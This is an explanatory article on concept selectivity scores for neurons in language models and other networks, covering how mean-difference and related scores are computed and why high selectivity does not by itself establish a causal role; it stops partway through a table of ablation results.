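# Concept selectivity scores for neurons: how they are computed and whether high selectivity implies a causal role

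## Neurons, concepts and the question of causal role

A concept selectivity score measures how much more strongly a neuron in a neural network activates on sentences that contain a concept than on sentences that do not. Researchers compute it to find out what individual neurons in a language model respond to. A neuron that activates strongly on sentences about law and weakly on most others gets a high score for law, which can lead people to call it a "law neuron".

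The name suggests that the model uses the neuron to process legal text, but the score cannot establish this because it comes only from running sentences through the model and recording the neuron's activations. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model's output depends on those activations, and their results are mixed.

### Neurons and their activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, these vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (or multi-layer perceptron, MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding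 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as the channel through which the model's components exchange information.

Most of the neurons that researchers study sit in the feed-forward block. Let h be the vector that enters the block at some position. Neuron j has its own input weights w_j and a constant b_j, and its activation is

a_j = f(w_j · h + b_j)

where f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The block then multiplies each activation by that neuron's own output vector v_j and adds up the results, plus a constant:

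output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + constant

So the input weights fix when a neuron activates, and the output vector fixes what it adds to the residual stream when it does. (Some newer models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated block with a more complicated formula for the activation.)

Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, reserve the word "neuron" for these intermediate dimensions of the feed-forward block. A layer typically has four times as many of them as the residual stream has dimensions, and GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, has 307,200 in total. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron more broadly, as a single dimension of the output of any network component. By that definition, each layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons at its output, and each attention head has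 64.

The broader definition suits selectivity scores, which need only one number per position and can take it from anywhere. But a score for one dimension of the residual stream measures a somewhat arbitrary part of what the model represents. Inside the feed-forward block, the function f acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation in the residual stream singles out individual dimensions in this way, so a concept there may lie along a direction that matches no single neuron.

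A convolutional network instead applies the same small filters at every position of its input, which may be the pixels of an image or the characters of a text. Each filter produces a map of values, and researchers usually treat that map (a channel, or feature map) as one neuron or "unit". Na, Choe and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, studied networks of this kind that read text character by character. Their text classifiers had between 64 and 512 units per layer, and their translation models had 1,024 in each of 15 layers. They averaged each unit's values over all positions to get one number per unit for each sentence.

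Transformers also need a rule for reducing many activations to one value, since a sentence of twenty tokens gives twenty activations for every neuron. This step, called pooling, either aggregates over the tokens or takes the value at a special summary token that some models add to the input.

### Concepts and labelled sentences

Sajjad and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words that share a linguistic property, such as words ending in "-ed", gerund verbs or names of cities. Barez and colleagues define it more broadly as any distinct, reusable unit of information, including units people have no name for. A selectivity score requires a nameable concept, because someone has to decide which sentences contain the concept (the concept set) and which do not (the contrast set).

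In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues give the example sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu in the capital of USA" several layers of labels. "Obama" is a proper noun, a person's name and the start of a noun phrase. "Receives" is a present-tense verb and ends in "-s". Each label is a separate concept, so the sentence belongs to the concept set for person names and to the contrast set for words ending in "-ed".

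Some of the labels come from large collections of text that linguists have annotated by hand. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) uses four of these collections, including the Penn Treebank for parts of speech and the Parallel Meaning Bank for semantic categories. Instead of using hand labels, Na and colleagues took the ten sentences that activated a unit most, used software to split them into phrases, words and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words), and treated every piece as a candidate concept. More recently, Feldhus and Kopf report, researchers have also used large language models to group texts and name what each group has in common.

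All of these methods have drawbacks. Hand-labelled collections limit the search to concepts the annotators thought of. Matching strings takes little effort and covers far more concepts, but a concept set for "bank" would mix river banks with financial ones, and the score would average over both.

### Activation and effect

The temperature light on a car's dashboard goes on when the engine overheats, so a year of recordings would show the light and the engine temperature matching almost perfectly. But removing the bulb, or wiring it to stay on, would not change the engine's temperature. The switch that starts the cooling fan closes at about the same times as the light goes on, so it would look much like the light in the recordings, yet disconnecting it could ruin the engine. More recording would not distinguish the light from the switch, so someone has to interfere with them to find out which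 one affects the engine's temperature.

A selectivity score is a recording in this sense. It is evidence about whether a neuron's activation goes with a concept, but it doesn't show whether the model's output depends on that activation. The formula for the feed-forward block shows why. The score uses only a_j, so if somebody set the neuron's output vector v_j to zero and changed nothing else, the neuron would have the same activation on every sentence and the same score, but it would no longer affect the model's output. Most neurons in trained models do add something to the residual stream, but the score doesn't show whether the later layers turn that addition into a difference in the output, or whether the difference has to do with the concept.

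A neuron has a causal role for a concept if changing its activation changes the model's concept-related output. The two basic ways to change it are ablation and activation forcing. Ablation replaces the activation with a fixed value, commonly zero or the neuron's mean, so that it no longer varies with the input. Activation forcing sets the neuron to a chosen high or low value to push the output towards or away from the concept. Ablation tests whether the model needs the neuron's normal activity. Forcing tests whether the neuron can change the output at all, and a neuron could pass either test but fail the other.

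Both leave choices to the experimenter. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) reported that setting units of an image network to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero, so the size of an ablation effect depends on the replacement value. The choice of output to measure also matters. A fall in the model's overall performance does not establish that a neuron has a role specific to law or past tense, since ablating a neuron that helps with everything would produce the same fall. To show a specific role, the output related to the concept has to change more than other outputs do.

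Barez and colleagues require evidence of both selectivity and causal effect when interpreting a neuron. In their example, they conclude that a neuron corresponds to blue because it takes a large positive value wherever the word "blue" appears and stays near zero elsewhere, and because manipulating it shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Feldhus and Kopf distinguish between the same two kinds of evidence when checking a verbal description of a neuron. Input-based metrics compare the description with the text that activates the neuron, while output-based metrics intervene on the neuron and compare the description with the effect on the output. Feldhus and Kopf write that most of the automated metrics in use are still correlational.

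### Where the score came from

Researchers described neurons by what activates them long before language models existed. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, trace this practice through the neuroscience of vision. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel described cells in the visual cortex that fire in response to edges at a particular place in the visual field. Later work found "concept cells", which respond to one particular object largely regardless of how it looks. Neuroscientists also quantified such preferences with indices that compare a cell's response to its preferred stimulus with its response to others.

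According to Barrett and colleagues, sharply tuned cells drew attention partly because experimenters could for a long time record only a few cells at once. Studies of larger populations found that clearly tuned cells are relatively uncommon, and that cells with no obvious preference often carry a good deal of information about the task. These findings raised the question of how much the tuned cells matter. Researchers can easily silence a single neuron in an artificial network and see what changes, which is hard to do in a brain.

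Morcos and colleagues modelled their class selectivity index for image networks on indices from neuroscience. They take a unit's mean activity on the image class that activates it most, subtract its mean activity on all other classes, and divide by the sum of the two means. The index runs from 0, for a unit with the same average on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. They then ablated units and concluded that the index is a poor predictor of a unit's importance to the network. They noted that they had tested selectivity for classes, and that the results might differ for simpler features. Bau and colleagues had already measured something closer to selectivity for simpler features in image networks, which they called concept selectivity.

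Earlier work on text had found individual neurons that responded to specific features, such as the sentiment of product reviews, quotation marks or brackets. Na and colleagues searched more systematically, checking every morpheme, word and phrase in the sentences that activated each unit most. They found, for instance, a unit that responded to "legal", "law" and "legislative". To check these matches, they defined concept selectivity for text as the difference between a unit's mean activation with and without its concepts, divided by the range of the unit's activations.

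Na and colleagues credit the idea to Morcos and colleagues, whose main finding about selectivity was negative. The two papers are compatible because Na and colleagues claimed that units can serve as concept detectors, and recordings are the right evidence for that claim. They did not ablate units, but they did blank out concepts in the input and measure the effect on the network's error. In a news classifier, concepts with more influence on the error tended to have more units aligned with them (a correlation of 0.49). This is evidence that the concepts matter to the task, but it doesn't show whether any given unit does.

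By 2021 the score was part of the standard account of the field. Sajjad and colleagues list concept selectivity as one of five ways to evaluate an analysis of neurons, alongside ablation, and note that methods that only relate activations to concepts do not show how important a neuron is to the model's performance. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) calls the study of selectivity in individual units the "bedrock" of many approaches to understanding deep networks. Researchers still use differences in mean activation, now often to check descriptions written by a language model, and often for sparse autoencoder features as well as neurons. These features are directions in activation space that a second network finds by learning to reconstruct the activations from a few active components.

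### The other selectivity

"Selectivity" has a second meaning in the same literature, where it applies to probes. A probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activations, such as a word's part of speech from its vector. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the basic idea simple but reviews its methodological limits at length. One limit is that a probe can succeed by memorizing. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could learn to match the vector for "walk" with the label "verb" without drawing on any grammar in the model.

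Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one each time the word occurs, and trained the same kind of probe on these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can learn them only by memorising. Selectivity in their sense is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On parts of speech, with activations from the language model ELMo, the results were these:

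| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have relied on memorising much more than the linear one could. On a harder grammatical task, the selectivity of the probe with a hidden layer was slightly negative, meaning it did better on the random labels than on the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the method, arguing that a random task in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb is not much like natural language.

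Probe selectivity is a difference between two accuracies and describes a probe together with the activations it reads, whereas concept selectivity is a difference between two mean activations and describes one neuron. The two are easy to confuse because research on neurons uses both, and the survey by Sajjad and colleagues covers them under neighbouring headings. Durrani and colleagues, for example, ranked BERT's neurons by the weight a linear probe gave them. The part-of-speech probe had a selectivity of 14.45 with all 9,984 neurons and 31.68 with the top 400. The higher figure means that the smaller probe memorised less. It doesn't measure how differently those 400 neurons activate on nouns and verbs.

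The term "ablation" needs the same care. Durrani and colleagues set neurons to zero in the probe's input, after BERT had finished its computation. The probe's accuracy fell from 96% to 90% when they kept only the top fifth of the neurons, and to 17% when they kept only the bottom fifth. These results show which neurons the probe depends on, but they don't test BERT's own use of those neurons.

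## Computing the mean-difference score

The mean-difference score takes one subtraction. Once pooling has given a neuron one number per sentence, a researcher averages those numbers separately over the concept set and the contrast set. If μ₊ is the average over sentences with the concept and μ₋ the average over sentences without it, the score is

D = μ₊ − μ₋

The second average matters because some neurons are highly active on everything. A neuron that averages 5.0 on legal sentences and 4.9 on all others scores 0.1. A neuron that averages 1.0 on legal sentences and 0 on all others scores 1.0, even though it is less active on legal text than the first neuron.

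The harder decisions come before the subtraction: which concept to test the neuron for, which sentences to average over, and how to compare neurons whose activations have different scales. Na and colleagues, who defined the score for text, settled all three in one procedure.

### From a unit to its concepts

Na and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven datasets. Three were for classification: AG News (news stories sorted by topic), DBpedia (encyclopedia entries sorted by the kind of thing they describe, such as a company, film or village) and Yelp reviews (positive or negative). The other four were for translation from English, two into German, one into French and one into Czech. The networks read characters, so they have to build a unit's response to a whole word from letters. The researchers looked only at the encoder in the translation models, the half that reads the source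 sentence, because they expected the decoder to specialise in producing the output.

Their procedure starts from a unit and searches for concepts that fit it:

1. For unit u and every training sentence s, compute the average activation over all positions, a_u(s).
2. Keep the ten sentences with the highest a_u(s).
3. Parse those sentences into a grammatical tree and take every node as a candidate concept. "John hit the balls" yields the four words, the phrases "the balls" and "hit the balls", and the sentence itself. A second program splits the words into morphemes, which adds "ball" and "s".
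4. Turn each candidate into an artificial text by repeating it until it is as long as the average training sentence ("the ball the ball the ball" and so on).
5. Run these texts through the network and record the unit's average activation on each. This number is the candidate's "degree of alignment" with the unit.
6. Keep the three candidates with the highest degree of alignment.

Step 4 repeats each candidate so that short and long ones can be compared fairly. When Na and colleagues fed in each candidate only once, long phrases tended to score higher because they contain more material that can activate the unit. They also tried blanking out a candidate in the top sentences and measuring how far the activation fell, but this favoured longer phrases too, because blanking out "hit the ball" also removes "hit". They tried the selectivity score itself at this step as well, but rejected it because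 it favoured rare phrases.

Some of the resulting triples are very coherent. One unit in the last encoder layer of a translation model had the triple "what", "who" and "where", and another in the same layer had "sure", "know" and "aware". A unit in the first layer of a classifier had the years 1999, 1969 and 1992.

Other triples fit less well. The top sentences of one classifier unit all expressed a similar sentiment, but each of its three aligned concepts appeared only once among them. Those concepts, such as "absolute worst place", are examples of something broader that the parser has no node for. The method also can't align a unit with commas, because it only considers morphemes, words and phrases, and at least one unit seemed to respond to sentences with many commas.

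### The formula and its denominator

Once a unit has its three concepts, Na and colleagues compute its selectivity as

Sel_u = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (max a_u(s) − min a_u(s))

where the maximum and minimum run over all training sentences. The numerator is the mean-difference score. Dividing by the unit's range gives range-normalised selectivity, which no longer depends on the scale of the unit's activations.

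The contrast set consists of all training sentences that contain none of the three concepts. One unit responded to "legal", "law" and "legislative", and one of its most activating sentences is "Animal feed must be safe for animal health". That sentence contains none of the three words, so it goes into the contrast set and lowers the unit's score. If the unit responds to regulation in general, its score drops when it activates on sentences that a human reader would count as examples of its concept.

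When both sets consist of training sentences, the normalised score lies between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only if the unit is at its maximum on every concept sentence and at its minimum on every other sentence. A score of 0 means the two averages are equal, and a negative score means the unit is less active when the concept is present.

Some papers leave out the division. The survey by Sajjad and colleagues attributes the score to Na and colleagues but defines it as just the difference between the two averages. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) write the same difference as a formula, call it "Probeless", and apply it to words. For country names, they take a neuron's average activation over all the country names in a text and subtract its average over all the other words.

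Leaving the range out of the denominator can change which unit scores highest for a given concept, but not which concept scores highest for a given unit, because a unit's range is the same for every concept. Suppose unit A has a difference of 1.8 and a range of 3, while unit B has a difference of 4 and a range of 20. Unit B has the larger plain difference, but after dividing by the range, unit A scores 0.6 and unit B scores 0.2.

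Fan and colleagues use the score in this second way, to rank neurons for a concept, so their ranking favors neurons with generally large activations. They compared six ranking methods in three language models, measuring how far each method's top neurons overlapped with those of the others. For parts of speech, the plain difference still agreed best with the other methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and layer that they report. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, since quite different calculations pick out many of the same neurons. But all six methods use the same kind of recordings, and an error common to all of them would not lower their agreement.

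### Four concept sets

Na and colleagues computed μ₊ in four ways, always against the same contrast set:

- **Replicated:** the artificial texts from step 4, for the unit's three concepts.
- **One instance:** each concept once, on its own, which makes for a very short input.
- **Inclusion:** the training sentences that contain at least one of the three concepts.
- **Random:** training sentences drawn at random, as a baseline.

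Selectivity averaged over all units followed the same order on all seven datasets. It was highest by a clear margin for the replicated texts, lower for the one-instance and inclusion sets, and lowest for random sentences, where it was close to zero. Keeping one, five or ten concepts per unit instead of three barely changed this order. Because the replicated texts scored higher than single instances, Na and colleagues concluded that a unit's activation grows as its concept appears more often in the input.

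Selectivity usually means a difference between ordinary sentences with the concept and ordinary sentences without it, and only the inclusion set measures that. The replicated texts give a much larger number partly because of the averaging in step 1. For example, if each word counts as one position, a unit that takes the value 10 at the word "law" and 0 at every other word averages 0.5 over a twenty-word sentence that mentions law once. Over twenty copies of "law", the same unit averages 10, so its activation on the concept set is twenty times as high.

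The score can also exceed 1 on the replicated texts, because they are not among the training sentences that set the range. If the imaginary unit averages 2 on its most activating training sentence and 0 on the contrast set, its replicated score is 10 / 2 = 5. Real units seem to reach the top of their natural range on such texts. Na and colleagues called a unit interpretable if, roughly, repeating one of its concepts activated it at least as strongly as its top training sentences did. More than 90% of units in every layer of every network met this criterion.

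Sajjad and colleagues object that the artificial texts are often ungrammatical, so the method may pick out neurons that respond to something arbitrary such as repetition. A unit that detects repeated words would be highly active on "the ball the ball the ball" and would be assigned "the ball" as a concept. The inclusion results suggest that repetition doesn't fully explain the scores, because ordinary sentences rarely repeat a phrase and still scored higher than random ones. However, a high replicated score doesn't rule out the possibility that a particular unit is responding to repetition.

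### How much of the score is built in

The comparison with random sentences is less demanding than it looks, because the way the concepts were chosen already makes a positive score more likely. Na and colleagues took each unit's candidate concepts from the ten sentences that activated it most, kept the three candidates that activated it most, and then measured whether those three activated it more than other text did.

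The replicated set shows this problem most clearly because it uses the same artificial texts to choose the concepts and to score them. If a unit's activations on 100 candidate texts were random draws from a normal distribution, the three highest would average about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. If its activations on the contrast sentences averaged out at the mean, the unit would get a clearly positive score for three concepts it has nothing to do with. The random baseline doesn't correct for this because nobody selected the random sentences for their high activations. A better baseline would put an untrained network through all six steps and compute its selectivity in the same way.

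The inclusion set is a fairer test because the concepts were selected on artificial text but are scored on natural sentences. It still contains some of the ten sentences that the search began with, but these hardly affect the average for a word that appears in thousands of training sentences. A researcher could remove this overlap by choosing the concepts on one half of the data and computing the score on the other.

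Selection may also inflate another of the paper's findings. In the last layer of the news classifier, the number of units aligned with a concept correlated at 0.73 with how often the concept occurred in the training text. Na and colleagues read this as a sign that networks learn to identify frequent concepts, which is plausible. But a frequent word also has more chances to appear in some unit's top ten sentences, which it must do to become a candidate.

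Picking the three highest-scoring candidates guarantees a high average, but it doesn't guarantee that the three will be related in meaning, as "sure", "know" and "aware" are. These words have few letters in common, and a network that reads characters has no obvious reason to group them unless their shared meaning, or the similar sentences they occur in, helps with translation. So the words picked are at least as strong evidence as the size of the scores that these units respond to concepts.

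### A worked example

Ten sentences are enough to show how the plain and normalised scores behave. Four contain the concept, and a neuron's activations on them are 3.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 0.5. Its activations on the six without the concept are 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.6, 0 and 0.

The two averages are 8.0 / 4 = 2.0 and 1.2 / 6 = 0.2, so the mean-difference score is 1.8. The activations run from 0 to 3.0, which gives a range-normalised score of 1.8 / 3.0 = 0.6.

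Adding one more sentence that contains the concept, with an activation of 9.0, raises the concept average to 17.0 / 5 = 3.4 and nearly doubles the difference, to 3.2. But it also triples the range, to 9.0. The normalised score therefore falls by 40%, to 3.2 / 9.0 = 0.36, even though this is the neuron's strongest response to the concept so far.

If the extra sentence does not contain the concept, the contrast average becomes 10.2 / 7 = 1.46, the difference falls to 0.54, and the normalised score falls to 0.06. The last column of the table gives the correlation between activation and label, which the next part explains.

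| Sentences | Mean difference | Range-normalised | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Plus 9.0, with the concept | 3.2 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Plus 9.0, without the concept | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

A large dataset protects the plain difference from such accidents, since a single sentence barely moves an average over thousands. The normalised score remains vulnerable because the range depends on only two sentences, the highest and the lowest, however many there are. Suppose we add one concept sentence at 9.0 to a dataset containing 250 copies of the original ten sentences. The difference rises only from 1.80 to 1.81, but the normalised score still falls from 0.60 to 0.20.

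The range can also only grow as sentences are added to a dataset, so a neuron will tend to have a lower normalised score on a million sentences than on a thousand, even if it responds to the concept in the same way. Comparing normalised scores from different datasets, or using the same cut-off for them, is therefore risky.

### The score as a regression slope

The mean-difference score is a familiar statistic under another name. Give each sentence a label y, equal to 1 if the sentence contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and fit a straight line that predicts the neuron's activation from the label:

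activation = α + β · y

The usual method, least squares, picks the α and β that minimize the sum of squared errors. Since y takes only two values, the line makes only two predictions: α for sentences without the concept and α + β for sentences with it. A group's average is the single prediction that minimizes the sum of squared errors for that group. So α is the contrast average, α + β is the concept average, and the slope β is the difference between them. In the example, α is 0.2 and β is 1.8.

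A slope becomes a correlation once both variables are on a common scale. To convert it, divide by the standard deviation of the activations and multiply by the standard deviation of the label. If p is the share of sentences that contain the concept, the label's standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so

r = (μ₊ − μ₋) · √(p(1−p)) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the activations over all sentences together. For the original ten sentences p is 0.4 and σ is 1.08, which gives r = 1.8 × 0.49 / 1.08 = 0.82. The square of r is 0.67, so the label accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the neuron's activation.

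The outlier affects the correlation less than it affects the range. In the dataset with 250 copies, the extra sentence at 9.0 lowers r only from 0.82 to 0.81. But r also depends on how common the concept is. If only 1% of the sentences contain the concept instead of 40%, and the neuron behaves as before on both kinds of sentence, r falls to 0.59. The mean difference stays at 1.8, and the normalised score stays at 0.6 as long as the highest and lowest activations are the same. So researchers who collect equal numbers of sentences with and without a concept will tend to see a higher correlation than they would in natural text, where most concepts are rare.

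Several recent papers on language models use a standard deviation instead of the range. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026), which studies removing neurons to make a model smaller, computes a standardised difference between a neuron's average activation on prompts for a target task and on distractor prompts. These neurons can take negative values, so the paper averages their absolute values over the tokens of each prompt, and a strongly negative activation counts as a strong response. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) compares sentences about financial banks with sentences about river banks, and divides the difference in mean activation by the pooled standard deviation of the two groups. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses the term "concept-selectivity" for a different score, based on ranking the sentences.

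The link to regression also provides a significance test for the score, because testing whether the slope is zero is equivalent to a standard t-test of whether the two averages differ. The test assumes that the researcher chose the neuron and the concept in advance. If a neuron has a one in a thousand chance of passing the threshold by luck, a search through all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL would find about 307 "selective" neurons even if none were related to the concept.

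The two variables in this regression are the sentence's label and the neuron's response to the sentence. The formula does not include the model's output, and using more sentences or a different denominator would not change that.

A score can also take the model's output into account. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two ways of ranking neurons for a language such as Chinese or English. One uses how strongly each neuron activates on text in that language. The other multiplies that activation by a gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the neuron would alter the model's prediction error. The two rankings differ, and the paper's explanation is that a neuron can be highly active for a language even when the model's predictions don't depend on that neuron.

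## Alternative scores and the cut-offs they depend on

The mean difference is one of many ways to compare a neuron's activations with a set of labels. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought the scores from 19 studies into one framework. Nearly all of these scores can be computed from two lists, one giving the neuron's activation on each input and the other giving a label for whether that input contains the concept.

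Like the mean difference, the alternative scores leave out the model's output. The choice of score still matters because it determines which neurons researchers call "law neurons" and which ones they ablate. Two reasonable scores can rank the same two neurons in opposite orders of selectivity.

### Two neurons compared

Suppose the concept set and the contrast set are the same size. Neuron A takes the value 10 on one in ten concept sentences and 0 on all the remaining sentences in both sets. Neuron B takes the value 0.6 on every concept sentence and 0.1 on every contrast sentence. If the concept is law, A might respond strongly to the word "plaintiff", while B responds weakly to legal text of any kind.

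A averages 1.0 on the concept set and 0 on the contrast set, so its mean difference is 1.0. B averages 0.6 and 0.1, which gives 0.5.

For a single concept, the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues is

index = (μ₊ − μ₋) / (μ₊ + μ₋)

The index depends only on the ratio of the averages. Neuron A gets 1 and neuron B gets 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, but a neuron that averages 0.001 on legal text and 0 elsewhere would also get 1. The index works only if activations are never negative. For example, averages of 0.3 and −0.2 give a score of 5.

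The index also depends on a neuron's zero point. Adding 1 to all of A's activations would cut its index from 1 to 0.33, even if the feed-forward block adjusted its constant so that the model computed exactly what it did before. The plain difference similarly depends on a neuron's scale. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten and dividing its output vector by ten makes the score ten times as large without changing the model's output. Range-normalised selectivity avoids both problems, and it gives B a score of 1 and A a score of 0.1.

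The standardised difference divides by the typical spread within the two sets. For sets of equal size it is

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

where s₊ and s₋ are the standard deviations of the activations in the concept set and the contrast set. This rewards consistency. A varies a lot within the concept set (s₊ = 3), so its d is only 0.47. B doesn't vary at all within either set, so its d is infinite. If B's activations had a standard deviation of 0.05 in each set, d would be 10.

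Other scores use only the order of the activations, not their size. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen concept sentence activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen contrast sentence, with ties counting as half. A neuron unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5. For neuron A, the concept sentence produces the higher activation one time in ten and the two sentences tie otherwise, so A scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Neuron B scores 1.

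Average precision also ranks the sentences by activation. For each concept sentence, it takes the share of concept sentences among all those ranked at least as high, then averages these shares. According to Sajjad and colleagues, Suau and colleagues (2020) used it to find neurons for a concept. Chance level is the share of concept sentences in the data, so the score depends on how rare the concept is. For example, if a concept occurs in 1% of sentences and a neuron is equally active on all of those and on 5% of the rest, the neuron's ROC area is 0.975, which looks nearly perfect. Its average precision is only about 0.17, because five out of six sentences that activate it don't contain the concept.

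Intersection-over-union (IoU) needs a threshold that splits sentences into active and inactive:

IoU = (sentences active and with the concept) / (sentences active or with the concept)

Network Dissection, a 2017 method for image networks, applied this to pixels, and Mu and Andreas (2020) applied it to sentences. At a threshold of 0.5, B scores 1 and A scores 0.1. At a threshold of 1.0, B is never active and scores 0, so A scores higher.

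Tang and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons specific to one language among several, and used an entropy score known as LAPE. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, apply the same score to emotions in speech. Let P_c be the neuron's firing rate for concept c, the share of token positions at which its activation is above zero. Dividing each rate by the sum of the rates gives shares q_c, and the score is

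LAPE = −Σ q_c log q_c

Low entropy means the firing is concentrated on few concepts. If we count sentences instead of tokens, A fires on 10% of the concept set and none of the contrast set, so its entropy is 0, the best possible value. B's activation is above zero everywhere, so its entropy is log 2 (0.69), the worst possible value for two sets.

The newest of these scores compares whole distributions. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, estimate the distribution f_i of a neuron's activations for each of k concepts, average the distributions into a mixture M, and compute

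D_JS = √( (H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(f_i)) / log₂ k )

where H is entropy in bits. This is a normalised Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Its square is the share of the information needed to identify the concept that a single activation provides, assuming that all k concepts are equally common. Treating the concept set and the contrast set as two concepts, B gets 1 and A gets 0.23.

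| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.0 | 0.5 | A |
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.71 | A |
| Range-normalised selectivity | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| Standardised difference | 0.47 | infinite | B |
| ROC area | 0.55 | 1 | B |
| Average precision | 0.55 | 1 | B |
| IoU, threshold 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | B |
| IoU, threshold 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | A |
| Entropy of firing rates (low is selective) | 0 | 0.69 | A |
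| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.23 | 1 | B |

Neuron B is the better choice for telling from one activation whether a sentence is about law. Neuron A's large values might let it change the model's output more, but that also depends on the two neurons' output vectors, which none of the scores uses.

A special case in the Jensen–Shannon score would reverse neuron A's result. Fereidouni and colleagues set the distance to 1 whenever all of a neuron's activations belong to a single concept. If a value of 0 counts as no activation, this rule applies to A and raises its score from 0.23 to 1.

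The special case could account for some of the gap in their main comparison, which averages the score over the neurons in a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B and over the features of sparse autoencoders trained on it. The neurons average between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, and the features of the widest, sparsest autoencoder average between 0.45 and 0.71. The special case should apply mainly to the features, because they are zero on most inputs, whereas the neurons are active on all of them.

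### Sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the concept labels. A good score should be highest when the labels match what the neuron responds to, and should fall if the concept is too narrow or too broad. Their missing-labels test imitates a concept that is too narrow by removing half of the labels at random, and their extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad.

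They motivate the tests with six images of animals and a neuron that is active only on the three pets, two dogs and a cat. To see what happens with a rare concept, we can add 994 images without animals, on which the neuron is inactive. The scores for four candidate descriptions are then:

| Description | Mean difference | ROC area | Average precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
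| Pet (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dog | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Cat | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Animal | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The mean difference and the ROC area are lower for the label "animal" but nearly the same for "dog" and "pet". When the label is "dog", the cat image joins the contrast set, but it has little effect on either score because the set also contains 997 images that don't activate the neuron.

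The same thing happens in the missing-labels test. If a share p of the inputs contain the concept, removing half of the concept's positive labels at random multiplies the mean difference by (1 − p) / (1 − p/2) on average. For a concept in 1% of sentences, this lowers the mean difference by half a percent and the correlation by about 30%.

Only five of the 18 scores passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve (which average precision estimates). The mean difference and the area under the ROC curve each failed at least one test. CoSy, a 2024 method for checking descriptions of units in image networks, uses both scores.

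Researchers very often check a description informally by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most and asking whether the description fits them. This method failed too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it measures only the share of active inputs that contain the concept. "Animal" would get a perfect score for the pet neuron, because every pet is an animal.

These results are a good reason not to name a neuron by its mean difference alone. A neuron that responds to legal text in general would get nearly the same score for "court" as for "law" if it were equally active on both.

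The results are less informative about ranking neurons for a fixed concept. Removing labels at random multiplies every neuron's mean difference by the same factor on average, so the neurons' order stays the same. The insensitivity is even useful in that setting, since human annotators miss some instances of a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable score.

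### Comparing scores by ablation

Zhao and colleagues compared four scores by ablating the neurons that each one picked. They studied three models that take speech as input and answer in text, and asked them to name the emotion in recordings from three datasets. All four scores start from the firing rates P_c:

- **Firing rate:** P_c itself, with no comparison to other emotions.
- **Entropy:** the LAPE score, which gives one value per neuron. The researchers then used the firing rates to assign neurons to emotions.
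- **Deviation:** the absolute difference between P_c and the neuron's average firing rate over all emotions. The paper calls this "mean activation difference", a name that Oikarinen and colleagues use for the plain mean difference.
- **Margin:** the highest firing rate minus the second highest, credited to the emotion with the highest rate.

For each emotion, the researchers set the top 0.5% of feed-forward neurons to zero. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on recordings of that emotion and then on recordings of the other emotions.

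| Score | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
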